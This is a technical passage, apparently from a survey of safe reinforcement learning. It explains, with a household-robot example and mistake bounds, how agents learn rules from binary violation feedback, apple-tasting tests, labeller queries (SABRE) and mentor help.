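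An owner may allow a few accidents per run. The paper adds the remaining allowance to the description of the situation, so that "at the brink with one accident left" and "at the brink with none left" have separate entries. Only damage beyond the allowance counts as a violation. The allowance works like the eggs in the puzzle, except that it renews with each run.

### Safety critics

A table with an entry for every pair is impractical when the situations are camera images. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose acts, often relies on a *safety critic* instead. This is a network that estimates the discounted probability of future failure, and it learns by a similar recursion:

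$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[d+(1-d)\,\gamma\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

If the action causes failure now, its value is 1. Otherwise, its value is that of the next step multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The agent avoids actions whose value exceeds a threshold.

The discount makes distant failures look unlikely. With $\gamma=0.9$, an act that makes failure certain on the third step has a value of 0.81, but one that makes it certain on the twentieth has a value of only 0.14. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would accept the second act, whereas the table in barrier learning would eventually mark both. But the table treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a certain fall, while a critic can weigh them differently. A single false alarm would also make the table ban a harmless act for good.

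The table assumes the agent will take the best available action next, while a critic of this kind assumes it will follow its current policy. With such a critic, an agent that drives badly near the stairs may rate the whole landing as dangerous. Both methods need a flag for each step rather than one label for a whole run.

### When no safe action is known at the start

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies how violations accumulate when the agent starts without knowing any safe action. Each situation has a hidden cost between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold. The agent gets a noisy reading of the cost when it arrives. A yes/no flag fits this model if the cost is the probability of a flag, because the flag, counted as 1 or 0, then equals the cost plus noise that averages zero.

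Their algorithm treats a situation as safe until the readings make that implausible. It then works backwards from the unsafe situations, much as barrier learning does, and also marks as unsafe any situation in which every action might lead to an unsafe one. They measure the severity of violations by adding up the amounts by which costs exceed the threshold, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones.

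With $S$ situations and $T$ steps, they prove that total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$, plus a fixed amount for learning where each act leads. A hundred times as many steps produces about ten times as much violation, so the average per step falls towards zero. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general if it keeps its average shortfall in reward below about 4% of the maximum in every environment. An agent can do better only by giving up reward, which in practice means being too cautious.

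The square root comes from situations that barely exceed the threshold. If a situation exceeds it by $g$, the agent needs about $1/g^2$ noisy readings to detect the excess, and each visit adds $g$ to the total excess, for a total of about $1/g$. A smaller $g$ therefore produces a larger total, until $g$ is so small that the agent runs out of steps before detecting it. With $T/S$ visits to each situation, the total is largest when $g$ is about $\sqrt{S/T}$, and adding up over all situations gives about $\sqrt{ST}$. If every unsafe situation exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total stops growing with $T$.

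Castellano and colleagues don't need such a gap to exist in the environment, because their slack creates one, but they lose some good machines as a result. Xiong and colleagues' agent treats every borderline situation as safe, which leads to violations. Their bound applies to the total excess, so if the excess at each step is tiny, the agent could spend a constant share of its steps in unsafe situations and still stay within the bound.

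In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) show that total violation also grows with the square root of the number of episodes when there are too many situations to list, and they prove a matching lower limit. They assume that costs vary in a regular way with known features of the situation and act, and that every situation has at least one safe act, which the agent has to discover. They argue for bold exploration early on, so that the agent learns the boundary between safe and unsafe acts sooner and can respect it for longer. Their algorithm therefore gives acts that look unsafe a light penalty at first and a heavier one as episodes pass and violations mount.

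### Forgetting rare violations

All these bounds assume that the agent remembers its mistakes, so that a slot machine it has discarded stays discarded. A neural network, however, can forget what it has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with deep Q-networks, an early kind of deep reinforcement learning agent. The agent trains on a store of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of that disaster become rare in the store and eventually drop out. Nothing in the store then prevents later updates from moving the agent back towards the disaster.

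In the simplest test by Lipton and colleagues, an agent earns more the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. It soon learns to stop short of the edge, but with further training it ends up always walking uphill and falls again. Showing it past disasters more often during training didn't help. Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether disaster is near. It learns from a separate, permanent store of the situations that preceded disasters and, unlike a safety critic, uses no recursion. The agent's training penalises acts that lead to situations the fear model rates as dangerous. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On the video game *Seaquest*, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of disasters about the same.

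Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, traced the same failure in the game *Pong* to continued learning. They forbade the agent to move the paddle near the bottom of the screen and penalised every attempt. An agent that had mastered the game still made about 12 attempts per thousand episodes. This fell to 3 when they switched learning off, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. Removing the randomness while learning continued didn't help. At the original rate, violations grow in direct proportion to time, which is worse than the square-root growth that Xiong and colleagues prove for an agent with a reliable memory.

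Later work has found related problems in methods newer than deep Q-networks. Agents in a changing environment have a further reason to forget, because they must learn new behaviour without losing the old. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) found that a standard safe-learning algorithm forgot more than one designed for a sequence of tasks. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested a wider range of methods. One test used a simulated running robot that has to obey a speed limit while it loses and regains its legs. Existing methods generally failed to respect the constraint and retain earlier skills at the same time. Penalising changes to the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks helped only partly.

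An agent can also forget by overwriting its notes. *AMBER* (2026) studies agents that keep a written memory while carrying out long tasks on websites. When the agents rewrote the memory at each step, it still contained the website's feedback about an invalid action in only 26% of runs after two steps, and in under 1% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that could only add to their memory. They repeated it six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the add-only agents.

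## Learning only from what one tries: apple tasting

If the cleaning robot wrongly concludes that the owner forbids it to drive on the hall rug, it stays off the rug. The owner then has no reason to say anything, and the mistake can last for years. The robot would soon discover the opposite mistake, because it would drive onto the rug and hear "no".

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced a model of this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* and developed it further in *Apple tasting* (2000). The learner sees one apple at a time and decides from its appearance whether to eat it. It learns whether the apple was good only by eating it. Eating a bad apple corresponds to a violation, and leaving a good one corresponds to over-caution. Most bounds for this model count the two kinds of mistake together.

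In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give two everyday examples. Users often don't check the messages that a spam filter blocks, so the filter gets no feedback on the good ones. And if a court keeps someone in prison because a model predicts that they will reoffend, nobody finds out whether they would have done so if released.

The halving algorithm can get stuck in this way. Suppose setting 60 on the robot's motor comes up every day and most of the remaining rules forbid it. If the setting is in fact permitted, the robot makes one mistake a day for as long as it runs.

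### Testing what looks forbidden

One solution is for the robot to act whenever at least one remaining rule permits it. The robot is then never over-cautious, and each violation eliminates at least one rule. But it can commit many violations this way. If the limit is 0 and settings come up in the order 100, 99, 98 and so on, it commits 100, whereas the halving algorithm with full feedback makes at most six mistakes.

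Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's method uses occasional tests instead. The robot runs an algorithm designed for full feedback, but when the algorithm predicts "forbidden", the robot acts anyway with a small probability $p$. Suppose that with full feedback the algorithm would commit at most $M_+$ violations and make at most $M_-$ over-cautious mistakes. Over $T$ situations, the tests add at most $pT$ violations on average. Each over-cautious mistake can recur until a test exposes it, which takes about $1/p$ occasions. The expected total is therefore at most about

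$$M_+ + pT + \frac{M_-}{p}.$$

Setting $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$ minimizes this bound to $M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM_-}$. For the 101 possible motor limits, $M_+$ and $M_-$ are each at most six, so the robot makes at most about 55 mistakes over 100 situations. However, the bound grows with $T$ and exceeds the simpler method's 100 violations after about 370 situations.

Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that a learner can choose its tests without randomness and still make at most roughly $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ mistakes, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension.

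### Three rates when an opponent picks the situations

Raman and colleagues ask how the number of mistakes grows when an opponent picks every situation and the learner uses the best possible strategy. They assume that one of the candidate rules is true and the feedback is always correct. With full feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to $T$. Apple tasting adds a third possibility, growth in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

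The rate depends partly on how long a list of situations can be if each one might still be permitted even after all the earlier ones turn out to be forbidden. If the length of such lists is capped, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, because a robot that acts whenever some rule not yet ruled out permits it will commit no more violations than the cap. Any finite set of rules has a cap. Without a cap, mistakes grow like $\sqrt T$ if the Littlestone dimension is finite and like $T$ if it is infinite. Raman and colleagues combine these conditions in a single number, the *effective width*, which is 1 in the constant case, a larger finite number in the $\sqrt T$ case and infinite in the last case.

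A motor limit that can be any real number between 0 and 1 belongs to the last case, and the robot does little better than guessing.

### Choosing the order of the trials

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that receives a list of $n$ acts, which may include repeats, and decides on all of them in whatever order it likes. The paper compares this learner to a company that reads all its job applications and then chooses whom to interview, learning from each interview which applications are worth pursuing.

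This freedom makes the motor limit easy to find. The robot starts at the lowest setting on its list and works upwards until it gets a "no", which means every higher setting is forbidden too. It commits at most one violation and is never over-cautious, even if the limit can be any real number. The egg puzzle with one egg has the same solution, which seemed inefficient there because the puzzle counts every test, while apple tasting counts only mistakes.

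Devale and colleagues prove that mistakes can grow at four different rates, depending on the VC dimension and two other measures of the candidate rules.

The *empty-centred star number* is the size of the largest group of acts for which some candidate rule forbids them all and, for each act, some candidate rule permits that act but forbids the others in the group. When this number is large, the robot can try one act after another from the group, find each forbidden, and still not know whether the next is permitted.

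The *self-directed dimension* is the number of mistakes the best learner would make in the worst case if it chose the order of the examples and was told the right answer for each one, even when it refrained from trying it.

| Mistakes over $n$ acts | VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $n$ | infinite | infinite | infinite | any combination of acts may be forbidden |
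| About $\sqrt n$ | finite | infinite | finite or infinite | at most one act is permitted |
| Unlimited, but at most about $\log n$ | finite | finite | infinite | a special construction |
| At most a constant | finite | finite | finite | an upper limit on a scale |

The $\sqrt n$ rate is exact only up to a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$.

In the constant case, the number of mistakes is at most the star number times the self-directed dimension. The robot simulates a learner with full feedback, assumes all the learner's predictions are right, and then tests them to find the first wrong one. It chooses the tests so that any acts that turn out to be forbidden form a group of the kind used to define the star number, so each search causes at most that many violations. The robot then corrects the error and starts again. The simulated learner can be wrong at most as many times as the self-directed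 dimension, so multiplying the two numbers bounds the total.

If the self-directed dimension is infinite, the robot instead adds combined rules to its candidates, each of which permits everything that any of its component rules permits. A theorem about such collections guarantees that at least 38% of the remaining rules permit the same act, unless they all forbid everything left. The robot tries the act that the most rules permit. If it gets a flag, it can discard at least 38% of the rules, so the number of violations grows at most like $\log n$.

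Devale and colleagues expected only three rates. Output from the language model GPT-5.6 Pro led them to a 1999 construction that became the basis of a counterexample. It is a series of ever larger problems, with 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 acts. Whether the answer about the robot's first act is yes or no, the rules that remain include a full copy of the previous problem. If the opponent picks that answer at random, the robot makes half a mistake on average at each stage. With 3,263,442 acts, the opponent can therefore force at least two mistakes on average. The upper bound is about 78, and the true number could be anywhere in between.

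### One forbidden act and one permitted act

If exactly one act among many is forbidden, as with the 1,024 household objects, a learner that tries everything commits one violation and is never over-cautious, no matter who chooses the order. The star number is 1 because no candidate rule forbids two acts.

Suppose the flat has 100 cupboards and the owner lets the robot clean inside at most one of them. Each cupboard comes up 100 times, so the robot makes 10,000 decisions. With full feedback, the robot could make at most one mistake by refusing every time until the owner told it that a refusal was wrong. If it gets feedback only when it tries cleaning, no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 66 mistakes on average.

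To prove this, Devale and colleagues let the opponent choose the rule at random before the robot starts. With 100 cupboards, the probability that one is permitted is 200/301, with each cupboard equally likely, and otherwise all are forbidden. One try settles the verdict on a cupboard, so the only real decision is how many cupboards to try before giving up. If the robot is prepared to try $k$ of $d$ cupboards, its expected number of mistakes is

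$$\frac{2d^2+k(d-k)}{3d+1}.$$

For 100 cupboards, this gives the following averages.

| Cupboards the robot is prepared to try | Violations | Over-cautious refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 59.8 | 69.4 |
| 50 | 41.5 | 33.2 | 74.8 |
| 100 | 66.4 | 0 | 66.4 |

A robot may miss 100 chances to clean the permitted cupboard if it tries nothing, and may break the rule up to 100 times if it tries everything. Mixing the two does slightly worse than either. Choosing $k$ at random doesn't help, because every value of $k$ gives an average of at least 66.4 mistakes. This minimum is about two-thirds of $d$, so it grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n=d^2$ is the number of decisions.

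This argument depends on the repeats. If the list held 10,000 different cupboards once each, a robot that refused them all would make at most one mistake. If it held one cupboard 10,000 times, a single try would show whether that cupboard was forbidden. The problem is hardest between these extremes, when there are enough cupboards that trying them all leads to many mistakes and enough repeats that refusing them all does too.

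Raman and colleagues give a simple strategy that comes within a constant factor of the minimum, even if an opponent controls the order. The robot refuses each cupboard until it has come up $\sqrt T$ times, then tries it once. It therefore refuses the permitted cupboard at most $\sqrt T$ times. It commits at most $\sqrt T$ violations, because each one follows $\sqrt T$ refusals of that cupboard and there are only $T$ decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the robot makes at most about 200 mistakes.

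### When the owner's answers are unreliable

These results for both kinds of learner assume that the true rule is among the candidates and that the labels are reliable. If the owner once says "no" to a permitted act by mistake, a robot that believes exactly one act is forbidden will conclude that it has found that act and treat the truly forbidden one as permitted.

Raman and colleagues also analyse a setting where there may be no candidate rule that fits all the feedback. They measure *regret*, which is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best candidate rule. For any Littlestone dimension $L$, the best learner's worst-case regret over $T$ situations is between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{LT\ln T}$. With one forbidden act and 10,000 situations, that is between 35 and about 910 extra mistakes, compared with a single mistake when the feedback is reliable. Devale and colleagues prove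 that even if the learner chooses the order of the situations, regret grows at least like $\sqrt n$, rather than staying constant, whenever the VC dimension is finite and at least 1.

In some problems, the situation reveals only how likely an act is to be permitted. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, study Thompson sampling for such problems. The robot draws one candidate rule at random, giving more weight to rules it finds more plausible, and acts as if that rule were true. It therefore tests doubtful acts often at first and less often as its beliefs become firmer. They prove that the robot's extra loss, compared with an agent that knows the true probabilities, grows roughly like $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is now the number of features that describe each situation.

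### When a violation costs more than over-caution

So far, refusing to clean a permitted cupboard has counted as much as opening a forbidden one, but most owners would mind the second far more. *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints* (Littlestone and Long, 1993) gives an optimal algorithm for learners that must meet separate limits on the two kinds of mistake, but it assumes full feedback. Grant and Leslie allow different penalties for the two mistakes in apple tasting. The total extra penalty still grows like $\sqrt T$ for any fixed penalties, but its size depends on them.

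Suppose a violation is as bad as $c$ over-cautious refusals. In the cupboard problem, the robot should then wait longer before each test. If it refuses each cupboard $r$ times before trying it, it commits at most $T/r$ violations and makes at most $r$ over-cautious refusals, so its total loss is at most $cT/r+r$. This bound is smallest at $r=\sqrt{cT}$. With 10,000 decisions, this works out as follows.

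| Cost of a violation, in refusals | Refusals before each test | Violations, at most | Over-cautious refusals, at most | Total cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Weighting violations 100 times as heavily cuts the maximum number of violations to a tenth and raises the maximum number of over-cautious refusals tenfold. When one violation counts as much as 2,500 refusals, the guarantee is no better than that of a robot that never opens a cupboard, which makes at most 10,000 over-cautious refusals.

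No other strategy can avoid this growth in loss. If a violation counts as much as 100 refusals, the opponent can use ten cupboards that come up 1,000 times each. Trying all ten can be as bad as missing the permitted one every time. The same calculation as before gives an average loss of at least 645 for any strategy, about ten times the minimum when a violation and a refusal count equally.

The constant and logarithmic rates also look less attractive when violations do serious harm. Devale and colleagues prove these rates using methods that never refuse a permitted act, so all the methods' mistakes are violations. If one act among 1,000 is forbidden and each comes up once, a learner that tries everything commits one violation, while a learner that refuses everything refuses 999 permitted acts. Trying everything is therefore worse if the violation does more harm than those 999 refusals, as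 it might if the forbidden act were driving off the top of the stairs.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. If a violation would cause irreparable harm, the robot can't justify testing an act that even one plausible remaining rule forbids. The paper instead gives the agent a supervisor it can ask for help.

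## Asking before acting: SABRE

Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, SABRE ("safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning"), learns a rule by querying a labeller between runs about the acts it was unsure of. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards.

A simpler way to use a labeller would be for the robot to pursue its reward as usual, stay still whenever it reaches a situation where the remaining rules disagree, and ask about that situation later. This is equally safe, but Bennett and colleagues see two problems with it. A robot looking for dirt has no reason to visit the places that would teach it the rule, so it may learn the rule very slowly. The number of questions is also hard to bound, because the standard bounds assume that situations keep arriving with the same probabilities, and those probabilities change whenever the robot's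 policy does.

### The algorithm

SABRE learns the rule first and pursues the reward afterwards. It works as follows.

1. Collect the policies that use only acts that every rule in the version space permits, plus one fallback policy that the designer knows to be safe, such as staying still.
2. Among these policies, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the one that spends the most time in the region of disagreement. The robot earns 1 point for each situation in which the remaining rules disagree about some act. Cleaning earns nothing at this stage.
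3. Follow that policy for a batch of runs, then ask the labeller about every disputed act in every situation the robot saw.
4. Discard the rules that the answers contradict, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with the same set of policies.
5. Return to step 1 with the smaller version space. After as many of these epochs as a run has steps, train on the real reward, still using only policies that every remaining rule permits.

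Suppose each run has eight steps and starts 100 cm from the stairs. The robot moves 10 cm at a time, and the owner wants it to stay at least 25 cm away. The candidate rules put the limit anywhere from 1 to 100 cm, so they all permit the starting point. In the first epoch the robot stays there and asks whether it may move to 90 cm. The owner says yes, so in the second epoch it drives to 90 cm and asks about 80 cm. It gets seven yeses, the last for 30 cm, then a no for 20 cm. It has asked eight questions and committed no violations.

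Each epoch took the robot one step further, so SABRE needs as many epochs as a run has steps. A halving search would find the closest permitted stop with at most four questions, but it would first have to ask about places the robot hasn't reached.

SABRE could also choose its questions better. It follows a 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that requests a label for every disputed example it encounters, and Bennett and colleagues suggest that a more selective learner could need fewer labels.

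### Many runs, few questions

Let $H$ be the number of steps in a run, each giving at most one point of reward. Let $U$ be the highest probability with which any truly safe policy reaches a disputed situation during a run. Bennett and colleagues show that limiting SABRE to policies known to be safe reduces its reward by at most $HU$. This is because a policy can copy the best safe policy until it reaches a disputed situation and then switch to the fallback. Such a policy uses only acts known to be safe, and it loses at most $H$ points with probability at most $U$. SABRE's exploration is designed to make $U$ small.

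The main theorem covers a learner that wants to come within $\varepsilon$ points of the best safe policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the number of runs is at most about

$$H^4\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\;+\;H\,d_\Pi\; n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2},\delta\right),$$

and the number of labels is at most about

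$$A\,H^2\log\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\delta\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}.$$

$A$ is the number of acts and $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules. $d_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to cover all the places safe policies visit, and $n_{\text{Alg}}$ is the number of runs the ordinary learning algorithm needs to find one good policy. $d_\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient, explained below.

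The number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because each batch of answers at least halves the chance that the exploring policy meets a disputed situation, and each halving takes about the same number of labels. The number of runs grows faster because disputed situations become harder to find. If one run in 1,000 meets a disputed situation, the robot needs about 50,000 runs to collect 50 of them, and if only one run in 10,000 does, it needs about 500,000.

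Even in the simplest environments, where the robot can list all $S$ situations, the full bound on runs grows as $H^8S^4A/\varepsilon^2$, much faster than its first term, $H^4/\varepsilon$. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound on runs by 256 but the bound on labels by only 4. SABRE therefore suits cases where the robot can easily practise, perhaps for many thousands of runs, and the owner has little time for labelling.

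The *disagreement coefficient* measures how much the candidate rules still disagree once the learner has narrowed them to those that are nearly right. For the rules that differ from the true rule in at most a share $r$ of situations, the ratio of interest is the share of situations on which at least two of them disagree, divided by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any $r$.

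If the limit is 50 cm from the stairs and all distances up to a metre are equally likely, the rules within 5% of the truth are those with limits from 45 to 55 cm. Between them, these rules disagree on 10% of distances, so the coefficient is 2. The coefficient is much larger if the owner forbids exactly one of 1,024 objects. Each wrong rule then differs from the true one on only two objects, but together the wrong rules differ from it on all 1,024, so the coefficient is 512. SABRE's bound grows with the square of the coefficient, which here is about 262,000. This is far too pessimistic, because 1,023 questions would settle every object.

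The coefficient can also be infinite. Suppose the owner never naps. The rule "no vacuuming during a nap of length $r$" is then nearly right when $r$ is small, but the nap could fall at any time, so for every moment of the day some nearly correct rule forbids vacuuming. Bennett and colleagues have a more general theorem that covers some infinite coefficients, but not this one. The robot still never breaks the rule, but no finite number of labels can rule out a short nap, so it stays in its dock at every moment it hasn't asked about.

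### A test with 7,000 runs

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE five times, with 7,000 runs each, on a small artificial task with five steps and four acts. The agent can earn a high reward on one path while learning little about the rule, or lose a point per step on a second path and learn the rule quickly. SABRE began with the second path, so its early rewards were negative, but it ended close to the best possible total of 2.8. It asked for labels on about 0.2% of the situation–act pairs it encountered, or about 280 labels if all four acts count at each step.

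SABRE took no unsafe acts. An ordinary learner, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), reached a similar reward more directly but took many unsafe acts on the way.

Each candidate rule in this test was a weighted sum of safety readings and permitted an act if the sum was positive. SABRE can't check these rules one by one because there are infinitely many. For each act, it calculates the highest and lowest sums that any remaining rule could give. The act is in dispute if the highest sum is positive and the lowest is negative.

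SABRE committed no violations, which shows that the program works as designed, but its designers had made sure that every assumption behind the safety guarantee held. The real rule was a weighted sum, a safe act was always available, and the labels were always right. The reward and the small number of labels are more informative, because SABRE achieved them with far less exploration than the theorem requires. It used one batch of 100 runs per epoch, whereas the settings in the proof could require about 2,200 batches per epoch for a shortfall of 0.1 points.

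### When an assumption fails

Suppose the owner also forbids a strip 60 to 65 cm from the stairs, where a cable runs under the carpet, but the robot's candidate rules contain only a minimum distance. The robot first asks whether it may drive 50 cm from the stairs, and the owner says it may. Every candidate rule that permits 50 cm also permits 60 cm, so the robot drives over the cable without asking again.

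SABRE may never discover this kind of mistake. It asks only about disputed acts, which some of its rules permit and others forbid. If it updates the version space after every answer, as it did in the experiment, at least one rule will fit each answer, so no answer can show that all its rules are wrong. The robot could check by sometimes asking about acts that all its rules permit, but rare mistakes are easy to miss. If 1% of those acts are forbidden, 100 random questions have a 37% chance of missing them all.

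SABRE also needs the fallback policy. Wachi and colleagues object that in many dangerous settings no act is safe in every situation. Even a Formula One driver can't avoid a crash in a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Staying still is safe for a vacuum cleaner on a level floor but not on the polished slope above the stairs. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the fallback could instead end the run or hand control to an expert. If neither is possible, the labeller has to look ahead and forbid the step onto the slope, even though the step itself does no damage.

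Finally, SABRE needs a labeller who can judge acts that nobody has taken. An owner who can recognise a violation only after seeing its result can't help, because the robot would have to commit the violation to get an answer. A verdict on a whole run, the kind of feedback Low and colleagues study, doesn't identify which acts are forbidden.

The answers also have to be right. If the owner mistakenly permits 20 cm when the limit is 25 cm, the robot discards the true rule and treats 20 cm as permitted from then on. With 280 questions and a 1% error rate, the chance that every answer is right is 6%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to 92%, but only if the mistakes are independent, and an owner who misjudges a photograph once will probably misjudge it again.

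### Staying within the limit without a labeller

Wachi and colleagues' algorithm, LoBiSaRL, has no labeller and learns from noisy flags on its own acts. It assumes a *generalised linear model*, which scores each act by a weighted sum of known features. A rising curve then converts the score into the probability that the act is safe. The algorithm estimates the weights, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each act's score, and takes an act only if the result is high enough.

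An act can be safe now but leave the agent with no safe options later. LoBiSaRL therefore requires a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, that limits how much the situation can change in one step. Suppose an act has a pessimistic score of 10, the lowest acceptable score is 4, and cautious driving can lower the score by at most 0.2 per step. Over the 20 remaining steps, cautious driving could lower the score by up to 4 points, so bolder driving can lower it by at most 2 more.

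The standard for each step has to be very high. To make a 50-step run safe with probability 99%, each step needs to be safe with probability of about 99.98%. (The theorem as printed uses the probability of an unsafe step where it should use that of a safe one, which would make the guarantee empty.)

Wachi and colleagues compared five agents on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 squares. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time.

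| Agent | Reward, relative to the agent that ignores safety | Unsafe acts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Uses a straight-line model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the next step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking beyond the next step reduced unsafe acts from 3.3 to zero and lowered the reward by about 12%. As in SABRE's test, the true rule followed the model the algorithm assumed. The agent also started with ten samples.

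*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* takes a similar approach to repeated decisions that don't affect later situations. In each round, the algorithm finds the acts that at least one remaining rule permits and the acts that every remaining rule permits. An ordinary learner recommends an act from the first set, and the algorithm converts it into one from the second. When the constraint is a weighted sum, the algorithm can do this by scaling the recommendation down. For example, if the learner recommends a speed of 60 and a power of 80, but both must be halved before every remaining rule permits them, the robot uses 30 and 40.

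For such constraints, when losses are also weighted sums, the algorithm's total excess loss over the best safe act grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ in the number of rounds $T$. The best earlier result was $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the excess loss is 1,000 instead of 10,000. With high probability, the algorithm stays within the limit in every round. Halving the range of acts known to be safe at the start doubles the bound on the excess loss.

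In the egg puzzle, a learner that is allowed no violations learns nothing. These two methods avoid that problem because their flags become gradually more frequent as acts approach the limit. In the one-bit version of *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, an act exactly at the limit draws a flag half the time, and even the safest possible act draws one about 27% of the time. The learner can therefore use the share of permitted acts that draw flags to estimate how close the limit is. A robot gets no such warning if its owner says "no" only when it has broken the rule.

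### Asking a mentor during the run

SABRE asks its questions between runs and then starts over. An agent that gets only one run and can't undo a disaster has to ask before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies an agent that can consult a mentor at any step. The mentor shows what they would do, in effect a one-step demonstration, instead of answering yes or no. The agent gets no other feedback, and the aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

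In general, this is impossible. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right choice between two acts, and that a wrong act has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that can ask 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never at risk. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks questions less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough.

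Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known set that is simple enough to learn, such as one with a finite Littlestone dimension, and an act that the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. At each step, an ordinary learner proposes an act, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that act. If none is similar enough, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random so that the learner keeps improving. The learner makes few mistakes, and the similarity check keeps the risk from each one small.

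*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps from about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ to about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features describing each situation. The bound on the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, rises from about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows.

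| Features | Questions (2024) | Questions (2025) | Extra risk (2024) | Extra risk (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 6% | 10% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 | 52% | 53% |

With ten features, the newer agent may have to ask at more than half of all steps, and a camera image has far more features than that. It would ask this often because it has to ask about examples from every part of the space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

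Plaut and colleagues' main advance is to show that the agent also earns a good reward. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two acts, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and it can't undo a wrong choice. They prove that any agent with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor will also earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, on average, over a long enough run.

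The guarantee for Plaut and colleagues' agent compares it with the mentor, whereas SABRE's guarantee compares it with the best safe policy. If the mentor never vacuums under the sofa, Plaut and colleagues' agent can meet its guarantee without ever learning that vacuuming there is allowed. Their agent needs only one demonstration to act in a situation, while SABRE may have to ask about every act, but the demonstration doesn't show which other acts are forbidden.

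Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Among other things, it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is an open problem. An agent that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway won't ask about it, just as SABRE doesn't ask about the cable under the carpet.

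## One label for a whole run of behaviour: TraCeS

SABRE's labeller judges single acts. Many owners couldn't do that, but they could come home after an afternoon's cleaning and say whether something had gone wrong. TraCeS, an algorithm by Low and colleagues, learns from such verdicts, given at the end of a run or at checkpoints during it. The agent isn't told the labeller's cost function or the limit on that cost.

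TraCeS assumes that once a run has broken the rule, it stays in violation however well the agent behaves afterwards. Low and colleagues' examples are crashing, entering a forbidden region and overspending a fixed safety budget. The assumption fails for a rule such as "keep the hall tidy" if the owner is content as long as the hall is tidy again by the evening.

### A credit for each step

Under this assumption, the probability that a run is still acceptable can never rise as the run gets longer. TraCeS writes that probability as a product with one factor, or *credit*, for each step:

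$$\hat P(\text{no violation in steps } 1 \text{ to } T)=c_1\,c_2\cdots c_T,\qquad 0\le c_t\le 1.$$

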